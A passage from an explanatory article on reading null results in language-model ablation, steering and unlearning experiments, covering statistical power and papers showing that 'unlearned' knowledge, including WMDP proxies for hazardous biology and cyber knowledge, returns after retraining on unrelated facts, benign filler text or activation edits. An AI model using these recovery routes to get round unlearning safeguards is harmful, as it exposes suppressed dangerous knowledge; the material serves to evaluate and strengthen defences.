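# Interpreting null results in unlearning, ablation and steering experiments on language models

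## What a null result is and what it takes to learn from one

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. What it has learned is stored in millions or billions of numerical weights that researchers can't simply read, so they often study a model by changing something in it and observing the effect. They train it further, switch off one of its parts, or alter its internal signals while it runs. These experiments often give a null result, meaning a comparison where the experimenter detected no difference. Depending on the field, people take such a result to mean that dangerous knowledge is gone or that a component has no function, and either conclusion can be badly wrong.

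A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Because the calculation assumes there is no effect, a high p-value cannot show that there is none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, makes this point to biologists and reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly describe a non-significant result as the absence of an effect.

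### Three interventions and their nulls

Unlearning is further training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned (trained further) a model on all of them. An unlearning method must then remove the model's knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 authors, the forget set, while preserving its knowledge of the others, the retain set. Because the authors are fictional, a model fine-tuned only on the retain set has never seen the facts in the forget set and can serve as a clean reference. For every forget-set question, the benchmark computes a truth ratio, which is roughly how probable wrong answers are under the model compared with a paraphrase of the right one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with the reference model's.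 The test's p-value is the score, called "forget quality", and anything above 0.05 counts as success, so a method succeeds when the test finds no significant difference between the two models.

Ablation removes a component, for example by setting its activation to zero. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ablated each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In one task, the model reads four unrelated words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and must supply the fourth. If it still does so with a head zeroed, the result is null, meaning that the model performs as before.

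Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) is about the direction in a model's activations that tracks which language it is using. The vector goes into the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to:

h′ = h + α · Δ · d

Here h is the activation, d is the unit direction, Δ is the average distance between the source and target languages along d, and α is the strength, or dose. The result would be null if the model kept using the source language however large α was.

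Researchers hope for a null result in unlearning experiments but are often disappointed by one in steering, because a direction that looked meaningful had no effect. In ablation, a null is welcome if the goal is to prune the model, but not if it is to find the part responsible for something. The difference matters because a weak test makes a null more likely, which can lead researchers to miss a real steering effect or to conclude that unlearning worked when it didn't.

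Forget quality depends on the number of questions tested as well as the size of the difference. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates it as 2·exp(−n·D²), where n is the number of forget-set questions and D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With a gap of 0.25 and two authors to forget, n is 40 and the score is about 0.16, which is a pass. With twenty authors, n is 400 and the same gap scores about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes forget quality as a measure of detectability rather than magnitude, and every method it compares scores lower when the forget set grows from 1% to 5% of the data.

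How much we can learn from such a null result depends on whether the intervention changed its target, whether the measurement could have detected an effect, whether something else could have compensated for the change, and how wide a range of doses, inputs and models was tested.

### Did the intervention change its target?

A manipulation check tests whether the intervention did what it was meant to do. Huang's audit of existing ablation code suggests why this matters. An attention block computes an output for each head, concatenates these outputs, and multiplies the result by a projection matrix that mixes the heads. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, so it removed an arbitrary piece of every head's contribution and left the intended head mostly in place. Huang compared it with a corrected version that zeroes the slice before the projection. Across the 144 heads, the effects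 measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A null result from the faulty version would have provided no information about the head it was meant to ablate.

An intervention can be coded correctly and still fail to make the intended change. Researchers often locate a variable with a probe, a small classifier trained to read it from the activations, and then delete the direction the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a fresh probe after such deletions and found that it recovered its original accuracy in every case tested, so the variable was still there for the model to use. In other cases, the edit is very small. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied models that become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice, and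 tried to undo the change by subtracting a "persona" component from the altered weights. The models remained malicious, but the component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) includes a successful check. On 116 prompts where the model Minerva-7B already stated a true answer, the experimenters ablated the direction for the answer's token. This removed the answer in 99 cases, while ablating a random direction of equal length removed it in 3.

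That second arm is a matched random control, an arbitrary intervention of the same size that shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Size here means the actual change to the activations, which can differ from what the experimenter specified. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports experiments on how models explain their own answers in which one control received about 1.9 times the change made by the real edit, and several others received less than half. A control that is too large can hide a real effect by doing as much damage as the edit under study, while one that is too small can make generic damage look like a specific effect of the edit.

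### Could the measurement have registered an effect?

GPT-2 small scores 0.0% on Huang's arithmetic task. No ablation can lower that score, so every head looks irrelevant to arithmetic (a floor effect). On the copying task the model scores 99.5%, and an ablation can substantially reduce its confidence before any answer changes. The log-probability of the correct answer still changed under ablation on both tasks, so Huang ranked heads by log-probability instead of accuracy.

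Unlearning metrics can also be insensitive to what a model retains. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) describes a model whose forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03 on a logarithmic scale after unlearning, although it still reproduced the forget-set answers in full. The metric is computed on paraphrases, and when the same model was scored on the original wording, its forget quality fell to −31.05.

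A positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, is the direct way to check whether a test can detect anything. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used one on features from sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into many rarely active components. Each feature came with a concept it seemed to track, and the test measured whether ablating the feature hurt predictions of that concept more than other predictions. It did for 45% of features, against 0.5% of matched controls. The other 55% might have had no such effect, or the test might have missed it. To check the test, the paper also ablated directions built from the model's own gradients, which ought to influence the concept. In the smaller of two models, the test detected 90% of these. In the larger one, ablating them often had the opposite of the expected effect, so they could not validate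 the test, and a null result there is nearly uninterpretable.

### The arithmetic of a null

Power is the probability that a test detects a true effect of a given size. Card and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, found underpowered experiments to be widespread in language-processing research. What low power does to a null follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of an effect after a null = prior odds × P(null if there is an effect) / P(null if there is none)

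The fraction's numerator is one minus the power, and its denominator is one minus the false-positive rate. Suppose the odds of a real effect are even before the experiment and the false-positive rate is 5%. At 30% power, the fraction is 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and the chance of a real effect falls only from 50% to 42%, so the null result provides little information. At 95% power, the fraction is 0.05/0.95, and the chance falls to 5%. Someone who had good reason to expect an effect should end with a higher estimate in both cases.

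| Power | Chance of an effect after a null, from even odds | The same, from prior odds of 3 to 1 for an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 69% |
| 80% | 17% | 39% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% |

The "effect" in this calculation has to have a size. A design with 95% power against a 20-point drop in accuracy has only about 8% against a 3-point drop, so the same null can be good evidence against the first and nearly worthless against the second. For that reason the more useful figure to report is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a design would usually detect, by convention 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it for language model evaluations. For two independent groups of n items each, with success rates near p, it comes to about

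2.8 × √(2p(1−p)/n)

where 2.8 is the sum of the two normal quantiles, 1.96 and 0.84. At p = 0.5 and 200 items per arm this gives 14 percentage points. With 2,000 items per arm it gives 4.4. Getting down to a single point takes roughly 39,000 items per arm, which few intervention studies come anywhere near.

Experimental design can make smaller effects detectable. In most of these experiments, the model answers the same questions before and after the intervention, so the scores can be paired. By Miller's formula for paired scores, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally variable sets of scores halves the variance of their difference, compared with no correlation. Repeated sampling also helps when answers vary from run to run. In one of Miller's worked examples, which has 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.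 Related questions, however, reduce precision. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, accounting for questions that share a passage tripled Miller's standard error.

Papers still rarely state what their null results could have missed. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) is an exception. It tests, over 32 training runs, whether a model forgets individual facts more often than a predicted bound allows. For a fact with a bound of 5%, the test reaches 80% power only if the true forgetting rate is at least 30%, so the paper says that passing rules out only large excesses. Claiming that an effect is too small to matter requires an equivalence test against a range fixed in advance.

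Some nulls are counts of zero, and for these the arithmetic is easier. If an event happens at rate r, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1−r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Zero events in 1,000 trials therefore bounds the rate at about 0.3%, but a model answering a million queries a day could still produce about 3,000 events in that time. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports no self-corrections in 7,892 unsteered responses, which bounds the rate at about 0.04%.

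The trials have to be independent, and repeated answers to one prompt are not. Nadaf sampled several answers for each of 83 groups of related prompts and found no misaligned answers from one treated model. If the prompt group is the unit, as it is in Nadaf's analysis, the bound is 3/83, or 3.6% of such groups. Counting each answer as a separate trial would make the bound look much tighter than it is.

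### Could something else have compensated?

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy circuit to show how a removal experiment can go wrong. In this circuit, component C produces the right answer whenever A or B is working. Ablating A or B alone gives a null result because the other still carries the signal, even though the circuit has no other parts besides C. Repairing A in a run where both are broken, however, restores the answer. If C instead needs both A and B, breaking either one destroys the answer, and repairing only one when both are broken doesn't restore it.

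The two experiments test different causal properties. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour occurs on an input but would not have occurred without the component. It is sufficient if putting it into the right state produces the behaviour when the behaviour would otherwise be absent. In the "or" circuit, A and B are each sufficient but not necessary. A failed necessity test therefore does not refute sufficiency; it shows at most that the behaviour can be produced another way. In the "and" circuit, steering A alone has no effect even though A is necessary, so a failed sufficiency test does not refute necessity.

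Real models have many redundant routes to the same output. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives this redundancy as one reason to prefer steering to ablation, since removing one autoencoder feature may leave others that carry the same content. Other parts of a model can also compensate for a removal by changing their output.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ablation and patching experiments usually estimate an average effect over a set of prompts, whereas a claim that a component is necessary concerns what would have happened without it on a particular prompt. The average effect can be near zero even if a handful of prompts depend on the component completely.

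Nadaf's experiments show that different interventions on the same subspace can give very different results in one model. Removing the persona subspace (a small set of directions) from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to an unmodified model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing it from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The subspace seems necessary for misalignment to develop but much less necessary for its expression afterwards, though Nadaf leaves open whether the later removal may simply have been a weaker operation.

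Tests of sufficiency also need care, because steering can push a feature to values it never takes without intervention. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) reproduces a strong steering effect from features that separate entities a model knows from ones it does not. Swapping in values that the features take on real inputs recovered only a small fraction of the natural difference in how often the model declines to answer.

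### How far do the tested doses, inputs and models reach?

Nadaf's injections produced misaligned answers at rates of 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% as the dose rose. An experimenter who stopped at the second dose could have honestly reported that the subspace had no effect. At still higher doses, the answers became incoherent and the measured rate fell, so testing only one very large dose would also have been misleading.

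A null result can depend on the kind of intervention as well as the dose. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, ablation supported 45% of the autoencoder features, activating features where they are normally inactive supported 65%, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. Some features that appear inert under one intervention therefore have an effect under the other.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a null result from an attempt to steer a model's appetite for risk. The experiment tested one model, Gemma 3 4B, at layer 18, using one way of building the direction and applying the steering only at the last token. The paper limits the result to that configuration and does not take it as evidence that no steering method could work.

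Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, designed their study so that a null result would be informative. They changed prompts rather than model internals, and tested whether an emotional story sways a decision that explicit rules should settle. In one case, a mortgage applicant has a credit score of 672 and the threshold is 680. The experimenters added either a harrowing account of housing insecurity or a neutral passage of about the same length. As a positive control they raised the score to 700, which should flip the decision, and 82.2% of such checks across the benchmark passed. The stories had almost no effect. The standardised difference was 0.003, against 0.3 to 0.8 in comparable human studies, and the data were 18.7 times as probable under no effect as under the alternative they specified. They tested eight models in healthcare, finance and education, and a direct instruction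 to approve regardless reversed the decisions of seven. They limit the conclusion to rule-bound decisions.

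## Unlearned facts that return after training on other facts

Unlearning is meant to produce a null result, in which the treated model does no better than chance on questions about the forget set. In early 2024, researchers could still take such a result as a sign that the knowledge was gone from the weights. Within months, researchers in one experiment trained unlearned models on unrelated facts, and most of the forgotten facts returned.

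### Three ways to unlearn

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, by minimising

−(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set)

where α sets how much the retain set counts. With α at zero this becomes gradient ascent, which only trains the model to be bad at the forget set.

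Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on activations instead of answers. The experimenter draws a random unit vector u and keeps it fixed. As *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains, training then minimises two terms:

‖a′ − c·u‖² on forget-set text, and ‖a′ − a‖² on retain-set text

Here a is the original model's activation at some layer, a′ is the activation of the model being trained, and c is a large constant. After training, text on a forbidden topic produces much the same meaningless signal whatever its specific content, and the later layers receive that signal as input.

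Training on wrong answers is the simplest of the three methods. The experimenter turns each incorrect option of a multiple-choice question into a plain statement and trains the model on these statements in the usual way.

### Why low scores looked like removal

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 4,157 four-option questions as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge in biology, computer security and chemistry. They also introduced CUT, a forerunner of RMU that pushes a model's activations away from those of an "expert" and towards those of a "novice". On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in computer security, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

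Because a model might hold knowledge it doesn't express, Li and colleagues ran two further tests. Linear probes trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded from this that CUT had not merely hidden the information. They also ran an automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500.

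These checks were weaker than they looked. The probes read the same activations that the method had scrambled, so they could fail even if the weights still contained the facts. The prompt search failed on both questions it tried, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with an attack that works on up to 78% of such questions.

### A definition of removal and a test for it

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a stricter definition. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine training many models, some in our world and some in a world where the answer is 1949 and all the texts agree, and then unlearning the fact from each. If the fact is gone, nobody could examine the finished weights and tell, better than by guessing, which world a model came from. With Y as the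 answer, θ as the trained weights and U(θ) as the weights after unlearning, removal means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. It is also more demanding than it may seem, because weights that steer away from 1948 in particular still identify 1948. A model that has learned to avoid the right answer hasn't lost it.

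Nobody can train a large model in thousands of imaginary worlds to measure how much information its weights carry, but an attack can give a lower bound. If an attacker gets correct answers to four-option questions 90% of the time, and the options were equally likely beforehand, Fano's inequality implies that the weights carry at least 1.37 of the 2 bits in each answer. Chance accuracy of 25% gives no useful lower bound, because the information may be absent or the attack may be too weak to extract it.

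Deeb and Roger's attack, which they call retraining on T, goes as follows:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another. That Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man.
2. Unlearn all of them, written as plain sentences, at a strength that costs no more than 5% of the accuracy on the retain set.
3. Give the attacker 628 of the facts (the set T) and hold back the other 157 (the set V).
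4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, now in multiple-choice form, trying six learning rates for up to six passes through the data.
5. Test it on V and keep the best score.
6. Retrain the original model on T in the same way, and compare.

The comparison gives a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

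Treating the original model the same way matters because practice with the question format could raise a score even if no knowledge had been hidden.

This test differs from earlier ones in using independent facts. Experimenters had often fine-tuned unlearned models on the forgotten facts themselves, which could have taught the facts again. The speed of relearning helps show whether the knowledge had remained only if one knows how fast a model without it would learn. In Deeb and Roger's design, the attacker's data neither contain the answers to V nor make them easier to guess, so accuracy on V well above chance must come from knowledge still in the weights.

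Deeb and Roger checked that T and V were independent using invented names and random birth years. A model that had never seen these facts reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. Chance is 25%, and some of the excess probably comes from picking the best of many runs. The same check isn't possible for real history, because there is no copy of the model that was trained without those facts. For real knowledge, independence depends on how the datasets were built. For example, Deeb and Roger sorted the MMLU subjects into ten categories with little in common, and cut 3,260 WMDP questions to 785 by removing those that tested skills or resembled one another.

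### What came back

In Llama 3 8B, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for knowledge from pretraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and for dates of events, MMLU subjects and the filtered WMDP questions. These recovery rates are not corrected for guessing. If the original model scores 68%, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 37%, and a rate of 88% still means regaining about 81% of the margin above chance.

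Stronger unlearning did little to stop the facts from returning. Deeb and Roger increased RMU's strength until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back a high score on the forgotten dates. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr released by Li and colleagues, and it regained most of what it had lost.

One of Deeb and Roger's experiments works as a positive control. They taught a model the invented birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second. Unlearning could not change the layers that had learned the facts, so the knowledge must still have been there. Accuracy on the forget set was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge of this kind. They expect it to miss facts that an unlearning method hides one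 by one in separate parts of the model.

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned the whole model on the birthdays and then unlearned them in the ordinary way. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed below 35%, close to the score of the model that never learned the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that benchmarks like *TOFU*, which teach a model fictional facts and then remove them, may make unlearning look more robust than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

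Deeb and Roger found this exception when they corrected their dataset. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the facts. After a reviewer asked about repeated names, they replaced the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and wrong answers.

### Looking at the stored knowledge directly

Researchers can only infer what a large model's weights contain. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to inspect. Each two-layer network learns to detect whether an input satisfies any clause of a logical formula. A clause, such as "x6 and x15 and x11 and x10", stands for one piece of knowledge and appears in the first layer as a group of large positive weights on its variables. They tuned each unlearning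 method so that the network stopped recognising one clause altogether but still recognised the others.

After gradient ascent, the clause no longer affected the network's behaviour but remained almost intact in its weights. The cosine distance between the weights before and after (0 means the same direction, 1 means a right angle) was 0.000 in the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 in those that suppress false alarms. A second method, which subtracts the weight change that comes from learning the clause, produced distances of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively.

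Kodama and colleagues then trained the networks only on the other clauses, and the networks often recovered the erased clause. They counted it as recovered once the network recognised 80% of its examples.

| Method of erasure | Change in the clause's weights (cosine distance) | Runs that recovered within 60 epochs of training on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 46% |
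| Subtracting a weight change | 0.004 to 0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 0% |

Distillation trains a student network to copy the original on the remaining clauses only. The student's weights ended up at right angles to the original's, and the unlearned clause never returned, so the failure to recover was consistent with the weights. But 54% of the gradient-ascent runs also failed to recover, even though the clause's weights were almost intact. A null result after retraining is therefore better evidence of removal than one before retraining, but it doesn't prove that the clause was removed.

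In the toy networks, training on other clauses appears to restore an erased clause by moving the weights back along the path of erasure, rather than by changing them at random until a shallow erasure is undone. Kodama and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's movement during retraining lay along the line between its erased and original weights. The average fraction was between 0.91 and 1.00 for networks erased by subtraction, while a random direction would give about 0.42 for a clause of four variables. They suggest that clauses partly share their features, so improving the network on some of them also restores features used for the erased one.

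### Suppression in language models

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence from a language model in *Erase or Hide?*. They scored every neuron in Llama-3.2 3B by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. A positive score means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative score means that it works against the answer. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive scores. With most unlearning methods, however, the negative scores grew more than the positive ones shrank, so the model had learned to suppress an answer that it could still largely produce. Yang and colleagues call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

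They then retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set and tested them on other forgotten facts, all of which the models had been getting wrong. Accuracy rose from 0% to 68% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, 53% for RMU and 48% for gradient difference. Training on 1,000 ordinary, unrelated instructions instead raised it to between 14% and 33%. These smaller increases are hard to interpret, because Yang and colleagues put random choice at about 33% and accuracy that starts at 0% can only rise. On a second model, Qwen-2.5 3B, the unrelated instructions raised accuracy after gradient ascent to 64%, more than guessing can explain. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty on the growth of negative scores to gradient difference, Llama's accuracy after retraining on a tenth of the forget set was 15% instead of 48%.

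Harmless retraining data vary widely in how much forgotten information they restore. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that similar sentence structure matters more than shared subject matter. They had a model unlearn ten of the fictional *TOFU* authors and tested whether it would give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test. When the model had been unlearned with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, while the second restored forgotten names within a few updates.

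Yoon and colleagues also re-examined an earlier benchmark whose results had been attributed to the subject matter of the retraining text. In that benchmark, models trained for more steps on larger datasets. With the number of steps equalised, "Lorem ipsum" filler text revived unlearned Harry Potter knowledge about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter did.

Their explanation is that unlearning suppressed the answers' shared opening, something like "The full name of the author is", more than the names that followed it. Once training on similar sentences restores the opening, the name follows. Paraphrasing the forget set into varied forms before unlearning spread the suppression more evenly, and after 50 steps of unlearning the names no longer returned.

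This may be part of why Deeb and Roger's attack works, since their 628 questions have the same format as the 157. It can't be the whole explanation, because they unlearned plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions. Not all fine-tuned facts resist recovery as the invented birthdays did, since the names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment also came from fine-tuning.

Facts can disappear and return even when nobody is trying to remove them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on biographies of fictional people and then fine-tuned it on new people only. Recall of one group of the original facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined for good. Early in fine-tuning, the new facts shift the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The model can no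 longer produce the old answers, but the differences between the representations survive. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift shrinks and the old answers reappear. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact build up and destroy knowledge. Subtracting the shared shift eliminated the collapse.

Palit and colleagues' distinction fits the results above, although they didn't study deliberate unlearning. If a method hides 785 facts mostly by one shared change, reversing that change for 628 of them will also uncover the other 157.

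### Methods built to survive retraining

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B and found a pattern of this kind. They split the model's activations on the forget set into principal components, ordered by how much they vary. Unlearning mostly changed the few dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified theory, the share of a change that T steps of retraining undo is about

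1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

where σ² is the component's variance and c a constant. When retraining has undone 90% of the change in one component, it has undone only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. Their method therefore removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, which forces the change into the minor ones. It worked best when added to two existing techniques, one that disrupts the layers thought to store facts and another that filters dominant components out of the gradients.

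| Forget set | Original model | RMU, before → after retraining | Combined method, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 25.9% → 30.9% |
| WMDP, computer security | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP, biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

Deeb and Roger's finding about RMU still holds on a newer model, but it no longer describes the best methods. The combined method also did little harm to general performance, with MMLU scores within about 1.5 points of the original 65.1%. Before retraining, the two methods would have produced similar results on the forget set.

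The last column may not show removal, because the formula on its own implies that a hundred times as many steps would undo the minor components as well. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited retraining can't reliably rebuild these components, because the corrections for different examples cancel out. However, their theory relies on a linear approximation, and they note that they did not test the method against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) claims only that a different method delays recovery, not that it prevents it. With that method, accuracy on WMDP also recovers more slowly than with rival methods, but it still rises substantially with enough retraining.

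A model may also fail to recover because unlearning has damaged its general abilities. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with severe general damage regained at most 1.2 percentage points after retraining. This null result is weak evidence about what their weights still hold. But heavy damage does not reliably prevent recovery. An equally damaged RMU version of Zephyr regained 28 points from near chance.

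Some recoveries involve no training, so re-teaching can't explain them. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), the experimenters took an unlearned model's average activation on hazardous biology questions, subtracted its average on general ones, and removed the resulting direction while the model ran. This restored part of the lost accuracy while MMLU scores held steady, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. The amount recovered depended on the unlearning method. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, another LessWrong post, reports a similar experiment in which gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery in any of 16 configurations. That null result is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because retraining recovered so much after gradient difference in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

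### When suppression is enough

Most of these attacks require training the model or editing its activations, which most users of commercial systems can't do. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, presents suppression as the more practical aim because removal may require changing every parameter, can damage the model and is hard to guarantee. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) treats suppression as a defence that holds under standard conditions against people who can only send prompts, but warns that adversarial prompts may still recover the knowledge.

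Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only a model's outputs, and acknowledged that CUT doesn't stop people from retraining open models. The later results don't refute that narrower claim. But Li and colleagues also expected unlearning to reduce the risk from customers who fine-tune a closed model through its provider, and Deeb and Roger's attack needs little more than fine-tuning access. The risk therefore depends on who can train the model, which can include people who never see its weights. A provider could refuse training data on forbidden subjects, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless sentences with the right structure would be much harder to screen out.

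Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that knowledge be hard enough to access, but they object that this is difficult to measure. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks before people broke it with handwritten ones, so the failure of one attack is weak evidence that the next will fail. Removing a fact would defeat every attack that tries to recover it from the model, so they aim for removal even though some uses need less. They ask researchers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to access, and *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) recommends the same for systems that users can access only through an API.

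Removal is not enough for some purposes either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats removal from the parameters and suppression of outputs as different goals, neither of which guarantees the other. An image model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw him using what it learned from other data. A copyright holder worried about those drawings would want an output filter, whereas someone who has asked a company to erase their personal data may not care about the outputs and may want the data's influence removed from the model.

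## Testing measures of forgetting on models whose knowledge is known

Researchers usually judge unlearning by a score computed from the model's answers after unlearning, without retraining it. How strong a low score is as evidence of forgetting depends on the metric. Researchers can calibrate a metric by computing it on models known to have learned the facts and on models known not to have, then checking whether the scores differ between the two groups.

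### Sixty models with known histories

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 metrics this way, using Llama-3.2 1B. The target facts came from *TOFU*, a dataset about fictional authors, and were covered by 400 questions about 20 of them. Thirty models were trained on these facts, and another thirty never saw them.

A metric might separate the two pools by something other than knowledge, such as familiarity with the question format, so the training data varied within each pool. Some models learned the facts from questions and answers, others from paraphrases or long biographies. The models without the facts were trained on the other 180 authors, and some were also trained on wrong answers to the target questions or on biographies of celebrities. Each pool had 30 models, one for each combination of three kinds of data, five learning rates and two stopping points.

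They define a metric's faithfulness as its ability to separate the pools, and measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer, has an AUC of 0.79, so it puts about 710 of the 900 possible pairs in the right order. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how it can go wrong with the reference answer "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling". The reply "J.K. Rowling is their author" is correct but matches only two of the ten words in order. A reply that uses the full wording of the reference but names "Jhon" matches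 eight, so the correct reply is scored as showing more forgetting than the wrong one. The paper's results on a version of *TOFU* imply an average ROUGE score of about 0.42 for a Phi-1.5B model that never saw the forget set, and 0.47 for one that learned it and had no unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls it "spurious unlearning" when a model rewords the sensitive answer and the metric counts this as success.

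Thirty models per pool is a small sample. An AUC of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.06 even if all 60 models are treated as independent, and these models share only six training sets. Small differences between metrics may therefore be due to chance.

The pools also leave out the most important case, a model that holds knowledge it doesn't express. Unlearning may produce such a model, but the models in the pools that have the facts express them freely. A metric could therefore separate the pools perfectly and still miss every model with unexpressed knowledge.

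### Quantization and relearning as stress tests

To cover that case, Dorna and colleagues took roughly 400 models treated with eight unlearning methods. For each metric, they found the cutoff that best separated the two pools. They kept the unlearned models that fell on the "forgotten" side and had lost no more than 20% of their general performance, then applied two interventions to these models.

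Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, in this case 4 bits each. It can't teach the model any facts, so if the score jumps afterwards, the metric had probably missed knowledge that was already there. If m and m′ are the scores before and after, with higher scores meaning more knowledge, the robustness score is

Q = min(m / m′, 1)

Relearning here is one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set itself. The score should rise this time, because the training data contain the answers. But it should rise no faster than it does for a retain model, which has never seen the facts before:

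R = min(gain of the retain model / gain of the unlearned model, 1)

The retain model provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger avoided needing by retraining on independent facts.

ROUGE gets a score of 0.93 under quantization but only 0.48 under relearning. It would get 0.48 if every unlearned model gained about twice as much from relearning as the retain model did. Many of the models whose ROUGE scores indicated forgetting therefore still held something that made the facts easier to relearn.

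The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, so it is low if either one is low. A metric that gave every model the same number would be perfectly stable, but its AUC would be 0.5. The table shows five of the 12 metrics, including the best and the worst.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
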